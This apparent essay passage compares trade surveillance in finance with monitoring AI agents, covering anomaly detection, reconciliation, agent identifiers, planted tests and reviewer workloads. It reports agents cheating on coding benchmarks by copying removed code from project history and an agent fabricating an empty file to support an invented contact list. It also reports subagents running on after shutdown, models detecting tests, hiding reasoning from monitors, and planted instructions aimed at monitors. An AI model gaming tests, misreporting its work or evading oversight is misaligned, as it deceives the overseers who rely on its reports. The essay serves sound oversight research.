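1. It splits each trajectory into single actions, and a language model summarises what each one was for, without details of the particular project.
2. A second model turns each summary into a list of 3,072 numbers, and the software uses these lists to place the actions on a two-dimensional map, with similar ones close together.
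3. At each point on the map, the tool measures how densely each group's actions cluster, and subtracts the average density of the other groups.
4. A person looks at the areas with the largest differences, reads a few of the actions there, and decides whether anything is wrong.

Suppose 12% of one model's actions fall in some small area, compared with 1% and 3% for two other models. Those two average 2%, so the difference is 10 percentage points and the area stands out. If all three models had 12%, the difference would be zero.

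Zhong and colleagues tried this on more than 63,000 actions from three coding tests. One test, Commit0, asks agents to rewrite code that somebody has removed from a project. The map showed an unusual cluster for the model MiniMax-M2.5, which had been finding the original code in the project's history and copying it. When the test's maintainers closed this previously unknown loophole, the model's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and four other models lost about 12.5 points each. The tool also found two kinds of cheating that others had already discovered. Each of the three findings took less than ten minutes of human review.

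Reviewers who followed Hodoscope's suggested order would have reached the first clear case of cheating after an average of 1, 4 and 3 actions in the three tests, compared with 6, 91 and 29 in random order. When the researchers added descriptions of the cheating they had found to the instructions of weaker AI judges, the judges became up to 6.5 percentage points more likely to rate a bad case as more suspicious than a good one.

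However, the cheating in these tests was fairly common. In one test it involved 2% of a model's actions, enough to form a visible cluster, which a single act of sabotage among 50 million transcripts would not do. Hodoscope would also miss misconduct that every group commits equally often, just as comparing Nasdaq dealers in the same stock with one another would have made the missing odd eighths look normal. A developer whose agents all use the same model can compare tasks instead. Zhong and colleagues did this with GPT-5, comparing its behaviour on ordinary tasks with its behaviour on tasks it could pass only by cheating.

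### Agents that work together

A monitor that examines each agent separately can also miss problems that arise between agents. Mitchell and colleagues point out that a task shared by several agents can fail because one of them doesn't pass on information that another needs. Each agent's own record might still look reasonable.

Auto mode already partly accounts for how agents work together. When an agent gives a subagent a task, the subagent receives it as a user message, so a classifier that saw only the subagent's record would treat the task as authorised by a person. Anthropic therefore runs the classifier when the agent hands out the task, and again on the subagent's full history when the work comes back. These checks cover instructions passed between agents, but an agent might also copy something it saw another agent do.

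An outbreak of cheating could also take up a lot of reviewers' time. At Vaid's rates, if half of a 256-agent network had a cheating neighbour, about 59 agents would cheat, which is more cases than Anthropic's reviewers read in a week. A monitor that grouped these agents by contact could present them as a single case.

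## Which surveillance practices carry over to AI agents, and which do not?

Several people have already suggested that AI developers learn from finance. Phil Venables, who has run information security at Goldman Sachs and Google Cloud, drew lessons from high-speed trading in *High Frequency Trading and Lessons for Agentic AI* (May 2026). The blogger meelod, in *Useful Is Not Governable*, points out that the comparison isn't new. Meelod concludes from Knight Capital's 45-minute trading failure that once a system acts by itself, people can't approve each action and have to control the conditions under which it can act.

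*The Blueprint Already Exists*, by another blogger, ssavitt, makes the strongest claim, that the structural identity between trade surveillance and AI agent monitoring "is not approximate. It is exact." If so, a developer could translate a bank's compliance manual line by line into rules for AI agents.

### Are the two problems identical?

In both fields, ssavitt argues, an automated system acts for somebody who may later have to prove that the action was appropriate. The result alone can't prove this, because a careful decision and a lucky one can turn out equally well. The essay doesn't propose importing financial rules wholesale, but it pairs four financial mechanisms with counterparts for agents. Some of the pairs match better than others:

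| In finance | Proposed counterpart for agents | How well they match |
|---|---|---|
| Brokers document how they chose where to send an order | A record, made at the time, of what the agent saw, its instructions, its alternatives and its action | Fairly well, though an agent's alternatives are much harder to list than a dozen exchanges |
| Brokers keep records that nobody can alter | Unalterable records that let somebody replay the decision | Partly, because the same agent may act differently in the replay |
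| A clearing house stands between buyer and seller | A gate that blocks any action without a valid, current and unused authorisation | Poorly |
| Surveillance looks for signs of manipulation | Monitoring for departures from an agent's normal behaviour | Well for an agent with one narrow job, less well for one that does anything its user asks |

A clearing house becomes the buyer to every seller and the seller to every buyer, so if one side of a trade goes bankrupt, the other still gets paid. It protects traders by taking on their risk, which the proposed gate does not do. The gate is much closer to a broker's hard block. It could still be worth building, but if a person had to authorise every consequential action, the developer would face the problem from Anthropic's experiment, in which testers approved 86% of the dangerous commands. The gate would then keep thorough records of approvals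 that people had given without thinking.

Each record would include a hash, a short code computed from the agent's inputs that changes if anyone alters a single character of them. A hash protects only the records that exist, so it would not have revealed that badly configured feeds had left billions of order messages out of JPMorgan's surveillance.

The essay ends with a section called "The Commercial Position", which argues that a company selling this infrastructure could hold a defensible position for ten to twenty years. The essay also reviews four existing systems, finds that each falls short of the design it proposes, and invites people building in the area to get in touch. Such a company would benefit greatly if the two problems matched exactly.

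ssavitt shows the same tendency in reading FINRA's 2026 oversight report as bringing agents' decisions under existing record-keeping rules. The report creates no new obligations. InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback* lists the difficulty of tracing an agent's decisions among several potential risks on which FINRA wants to hear from firms. Existing rules may well cover some of an agent's records anyway, but that is a weaker claim than ssavitt's.

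### Reconciliation

Reconciliation, which compares two records of the same activity, probably carries over best because nobody has to define misconduct to use it. At least one of the records must not have passed through the monitor.

The second record could come from tool providers. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) proposes that both the company running an agent and the providers of the tools it uses keep logs, because the company's log helps to show how a tool affects the agent's behaviour, while the provider's log may reveal more about the impacts of the tool itself. Having both logs also makes it possible to reconcile them. Suppose that a code-hosting service logs 12,000 changes by a company's agents in one day, but the trajectories that reached the monitor contain only 11,940. The other 60 came from runs that the monitor never received or from actions missing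 from an agent's own record, and either would be worth investigating.

Developers can count every run of a model they host, no matter which program started it, because every run uses their own servers. JPMorgan had no central point where it could count every order, because some of its clients sent orders straight to the exchanges.

The count leaves out agents that run elsewhere. Anyone can download an open model and run it on their own hardware, or combine systems from several companies so that no single company sees the whole agent. Chan and colleagues think cloud providers could notice the largest of these deployments by how much computing power they use, but small ones would go unnoticed.

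A developer also has to start the check from the right list. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for Australia's industry department, describes how subagents can keep running without supervision after a company shuts down the agent that gave them work, unless the shutdown reaches them too. A check that starts from the company's list of active agents would miss them, just as a bank can't reconcile its records with those of a trading venue it has forgotten. Starting from the tool provider's log would reveal them as soon as they did something.

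### Agent identifiers

In the example with 60 missing changes, the company still has to find out which agents made them. Chan and colleagues propose agent identifiers, which an agent's operator attaches to some of its outputs. For a request to a website, the identifier could be an extra line in the header. The identifier could point to an "agent card" that lists the underlying model, the agent's goals and permissions, and the people responsible for it. If a regulator heard that an agent was running a financial scam, it could look up the card and ask the operator to investigate or shut the agent down. Chan and colleagues compare this to how the CFTC collects personal details from large traders so that it can add up their activity across accounts and brokers.

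A trader remains the same person from one day to the next, but what counts as one agent is less obvious. A company may start a thousand copies from the same model and instructions, and each may exist for only ten minutes. Reid and colleagues recommend giving every running copy its own identifier, linked to a named owner who is accountable for it. An investigator can then tell which copy deleted a database.

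Recording only the copy and its owner in each identifier isn't enough to find a fault that all the copies share. Suppose 40 copies, belonging to 25 owners, raise one alert each. No single copy or owner stands out, but 38 of the 40 run a model version that accounts for only 5% of the company's agents, when about two would be expected by chance. The company can see this only if each identifier also records the model version. The identifier should probably record the instructions and the parent agent as well.

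Identifiers are useless if agents act through shared accounts. If ten agents use the same login, or borrow an employee's, the tool provider's log shows only that login. Reid and colleagues say the technology to prevent this already exists inside companies. The problem is harder between companies, because nobody issues common identifiers to agents as the CAT does to investors. A dishonest user could also remove an identifier, although a bank or shop could refuse requests without one.

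The dispute over names in the CAT would probably recur with AI agents too. Chan and colleagues warn that if agents do much of a person's shopping, banking and correspondence, information about the agents is practically information about the person. They suggest giving investigators identifying details only when the investigators can show a compelling need. US regulators ended up with a similar arrangement for the CAT.

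### Alerts that combine several agents

Once agents have identifiers, a monitor can look for problems that are not visible in any single trajectory. Collusion, for example, needs at least two participants, so Chan and colleagues suggest tracking which agents have dealt with one another and raising an alert if their prices move together. They also give the example of many agents moving money or data at the same time, which is harmless when one agent does it but could overload a system when thousands do.

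Reid and colleagues describe a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies share files and a group chat. In mid-2025, four agents were organising an event when OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. o3 asked Claude Sonnet to look the list up, and Sonnet created an empty file with a suitable name instead of replying that there was no list. Every agent that later found the file took it as proof that the list existed. The four agents searched for four days, more than eight hours each, even though people kept telling them there was nothing to find.

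A monitor that read only Sonnet's trajectory would have seen an agent create an empty file, which agents do all the time. A better alert would trigger when several agents rely on a file that has no source outside the group. To support this alert, the system has to record who created each file and from what information. The false belief spread through the shared files much as a spoofer's false signal spreads through the order book, where traders mislead one another without communicating directly.

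It isn't clear how urgent such alerts are for most companies. The businesses that Reid and colleagues consulted in 2026 rarely connected their agents on purpose, apart from coding agents that hand out work to helper agents. The alerts are more urgent for a developer with 30,000 agents working on the same code.

Even a perfect combined alert may not identify a culprit. Harm can come from many actions that are each reasonable, with no decisive step among them. The investigator can then attribute the result only to the whole group, whereas Avalon's share and option trades had the same owner.

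### Tests of the whole chain

Developers can test their monitoring of AI agents much more realistically than banks can test trade surveillance, because a bank can't place a real spoof order on a live exchange. A developer can have an agent misbehave in a closed test environment and send the trajectory through the same route as any other trajectory. This checks the data feed, the monitor, the automatic filter and the people.

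Suppose a developer plants 100 such runs. The monitor receives 95 of them and raises an alert on 85. An AI filter passes 8 of the 85 to human reviewers, who recognise 6 as violations. The developer could truthfully report that its monitor catches 89% of the violations it receives, even though the whole system caught only 6% of those planted. The developer should work on the filter first, because even perfect reviewers would raise the total only to 8.

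Reid and colleagues recommend testing human reviewers in particular. They suggest using both invented failures and old cases whose right answer isn't known. For the old cases, some reviewers get as much time as they need to establish the answer, and the developer then checks how often others reach it under their normal workload. Reviewers can also try to reconstruct a finished piece of work, an exercise that CBOE's investigators would have failed. They explain what happened, why, and where somebody could have intervened.

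Pistillo and colleagues note that models are getting better at recognising tests and changing their behaviour, a problem that banks hardly need to consider when they use planted cases. A monitoring model might flag a planted case because it looks artificial, and its recall would then be lower on real violations than in the test. Replaying real incidents with small changes should reduce this problem, but there are few to replay, and they are all of kinds that somebody has already noticed.

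### Limits on reviewers' workload

NASD adjusted SONAR's thresholds until its analysts could evaluate all the alerts. An AI developer can do the same, but can also reduce the amount of agent activity that needs monitoring. Reid and colleagues propose a maximum workload for each reviewer. The developer would track how long cases wait, how long reviewers spend on each one, and how many planted errors they catch. If a reviewer's workload exceeded the maximum, the developer would have to add reviewers, slow the agents, or pause the less important ones.

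Agents are easier to supervise than traders in one respect, because a developer can pause its own agents at any time. A broker with a backlog can turn away customers, but it can't pause the market while it reviews the alerts.

Developers might not do so in practice. TD Bank's executives knew what better monitoring required and decided not to pay for it. Pistillo and colleagues quote Anthropic as saying that Claude sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for human input, and they expect competition to push companies to remove such delays. A workload limit that managers can waive in a busy week would probably not last long.

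### How to spend 50 reviews

Suppose a developer's monitor raises 100,000 alerts in a week and people have time to read 50, which is roughly Anthropic's situation. The developer could choose the 50 at random or take those its software ranks highest.

If the developer chooses 50 alerts at random and all turn out to be harmless, it can be 95% confident only that no more than about 6% of its alerts are real, by the earlier rule of dividing 3 by the sample size. The alerts could still include roughly 6,000 violations.

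Random review also finds very little. Suppose 200 of the 100,000 alerts are real. A random 50 would contain 0.1 of them on average, and reviewers would find none in about nine weeks out of ten. If the ranking puts 20 of the 200 among the top 50, reviewers who start at the top will find 20 every week.

But the developer can't use that result to estimate the total. In the top 50, 40% of the alerts were real, and applying this rate to all 100,000 would give 40,000 violations instead of 200. A top 50 without any violations would be just as hard to interpret, because it could mean either that there are very few violations or that the ranking is bad.

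| Choice of 50 alerts | Violations found in a week, on average | Upper limit on real alerts if the random ones are all harmless |
|---|---|---|
| 50 at random | 0.1 | 6% |
| 50 highest ranked | 20 | None |
| 40 highest ranked, 10 at random | About 16 | 26% after a week, 0.6% after a year |

The mixed approach misses a few more violations each week, but its estimate slowly improves. The figure for a year assumes that neither the agents nor the monitor changes in that time, which is optimistic. The developer could also draw its random cases from just below the cutoff, as NASD did with near misses. If 20 random alerts from ranks 51 to 1,050 are all harmless, there are probably no more than about 140 violations among those 1,000. That limit is much more useful than 6,000, although it doesn't cover the roughly 99,000 alerts ranked lower.

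None of these methods measures how many violations the monitor misses. If the monitor flags one trajectory in 1,000, the 100,000 weekly alerts come from 100 million trajectories, of which 99.9 million raise no alert. If only one in a million of those contains a violation, the monitor misses about 100 violations each week, and neither random nor ranked review of the alerts will find them.

Reading unflagged trajectories at random is an impractical way to measure recall at this scale. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one in a million contains a violation, people would have to read about 3 million and find no violations, which would take more than 1,100 years at 50 a week. An AI model could read that many, but one model has already classified all of these trajectories as harmless, and a similar model may well make the same mistakes. Planted violations, tips from employees and comparisons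 with outside records are much better evidence of recall.

### Actions that nobody can list

Citigroup's compliance staff could list every kind of abuse, every product, and the 617 relevant combinations. This took them far too long, but the list was finite. No such list is possible for an agent with broad permissions. Reid and colleagues report that risk assessors often refuse to approve such agents because they can't assess activities that nobody can list. The usual solution is to restrict the agent until its activities can be listed, which also makes it less useful.

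Rules for AI agents are also vaguer than trading rules. Intent is hard to prove in a spoofing case, but the conduct is narrow, since it always involves orders that the trader planned to cancel. A rule that an agent mustn't go beyond what its user wanted could apply to any action. Chan and colleagues think real-time monitoring is best suited to clear rules, such as which tools an agent may use, how much it may spend, and which data must not leave the company. For these, a developer can copy a broker's pre-trade limits almost directly. Vaguer rules require judgement from a person or a model, and that judgement is hard to calibrate because two careful reviewers may disagree about the same case.

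### Deterrence

The prosecution of JPMorgan's metals traders may have deterred other traders, but switching off one AI agent doesn't deter the next. Reid and colleagues list dismissal and legal liability among the deterrents that don't work on agents. If trade surveillance is valuable partly because it discourages people from attempting offences, a developer that copies it for agents won't get that benefit.

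Penalties can still influence the people and companies responsible for the agents. As ssavitt points out, financial firms built their record-keeping systems because regulators required them to and senior officers risked personal liability if they didn't. AI developers don't face comparable pressure over their internal monitoring. The comparison with finance is therefore more useful for deciding how to supervise developers than how to deter agents.

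### Identical agents and related monitors

Copies of an agent can all make the same mistake at once, which is less likely among human traders because their weaknesses differ. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, has warned that trading agents could cause a "market meltdown" by all reacting the same way to the same signal (The Next Web, *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*, 2026).

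Repetition can also make a fault easier to find. If the same violation occurs in 1,000 runs and the monitor has an independent 1% chance of catching it in each, it will almost certainly catch at least one. But if the monitor misses the violation because it can't recognise that kind of behaviour, it will probably miss all 1,000.

An AI agent's monitor is often a model closely related to the agent, so the two may make the same mistakes, whereas a bank's alert software has nothing in common with the trader it watches. Reid and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 language models in which two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Shared mistakes also make a second monitor less useful. If two monitors each miss 20% of violations and their mistakes are independent, only 4% of violations get past both. If the second monitor misses half of the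 violations that the first misses, 10% get past both, so adding it helps much less than it seems to.

Using models from different companies should help, but only to some extent. The belief in the contact list spread among the agents in the AI Village even though they came from different companies.

Monitors that are language models can also mistake what they read for instructions. Reid and colleagues cite a count of 506 attempts in 72 hours to plant hidden instructions on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. If an agent copies such a post into its trajectory, the monitor reads it too. A trader can deceive surveillance software with misleading orders, but he can't make it skip a trade by writing "ignore this trade" in an order. Anthropic's classifier avoids much of this danger by not reading the results of an agent's commands.

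### Checks by outsiders

Outsiders exposed several of the worst surveillance failures in finance. Firm A in *Market Watch 79* and the broker Dinosaur learned of theirs when the FCA asked about suspicious trades they hadn't reported. Nobody oversees AI developers the way the FCA oversees these firms. Pistillo and colleagues write that companies' disclosures about what their internal agents do are voluntary and sporadic, and that each company uses its own measures. They want a US government body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, to set a minimum standard for these disclosures.

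There is no equivalent of the STOR for AI agents either. Public databases of AI incidents mostly contain harms that have already made the news. Reid and colleagues think the most useful cases are the subtle failures that companies discover internally, but companies have reputational reasons to keep quiet about those, so other developers mostly have to wait for them to disclose what went wrong. Banks can already read in an FCA newsletter how an unnamed competitor's alert stopped working, and then check their own.

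Independent checks therefore carry over in principle, but someone would first have to create an institution to run them. An auditor could compare a developer's server counts with the monitor's, choose the random alerts for review itself, and plant its own test cases without warning the staff. None of this would require collecting hundreds of millions of private transcripts in one place, where they would be an even more attractive target for hackers than the CAT. The auditor would still depend on the developer for the server counts, whereas FINRA receives data from many firms and exchanges and can look for discrepancies between them.

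### Readable reasoning

Most of the differences so far make agents harder to monitor than traders, but agents often write down their reasoning before they act, which can help a reviewer understand why they acted. Prosecutors needed three former colleagues to explain what JPMorgan's traders had been thinking.

An AI agent's written reasoning may not match what it does. Reid and colleagues accept this but still consider that reasoning one of the best monitoring tools available, partly because a model can't solve some tasks without writing certain steps down. An agent planning complicated sabotage may therefore have to leave evidence of it, but it may not need to write anything before a simple violation, such as deleting one file.

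This advantage could also disappear. Current models reason in ordinary language largely because they learned from human writing, and training them to work more efficiently could produce reasoning that people can't follow. If developers punish a model whenever its monitor flags its reasoning, the model may learn to hide the same plans. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend never using scores from safety monitors in training. Banks face a milder version of this problem, since traders who know that compliance reads their chats may move to WhatsApp.

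### Replay and retraining

A developer can restart an AI agent from a saved point, change one thing and compare the results, which a bank cannot do with a trader. Suppose an agent deletes a shared folder in 60 of 200 replays, but in only 4 of 200 when its instructions include the sentence "ask before deleting anything". In that case, the vagueness of the original instructions was a large part of the cause. The developer can also tell the agent in some replays that nobody is monitoring it. If it misbehaves more often in those replays, that is about as close to evidence of intent as anyone is likely to get.

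Replay is less conclusive than ssavitt assumes. The essay's design relies on deterministic replay, in which the same inputs always give the same output, but an agent may act differently each time, and the websites and files it used may have changed. If an agent does something harmful in 3% of runs, there is a 54% chance that it won't happen in 20 replays, and a 5% chance that it won't happen in 100. A developer that replays an incident a few times and sees nothing wrong hasn't shown that it was a one-off.

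Once a developer has found a fault, it can retrain the model and replace every copy, whereas a bank that discovers a bad habit among its traders has to persuade them one at a time, and some will agree but not change. However, a retrained model may learn to avoid only the behaviour that its training detects. Byrd's work on trading programs left that possibility open, because it used the same detector to train and judge them. Pistillo and colleagues cite a more worrying result, in which standard alignment tests failed to distinguish models in normal use from models that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned. To find out whether retraining has worked, a developer needs a test that was not used in the training. If it later trains the model on that test, it will need a new one.
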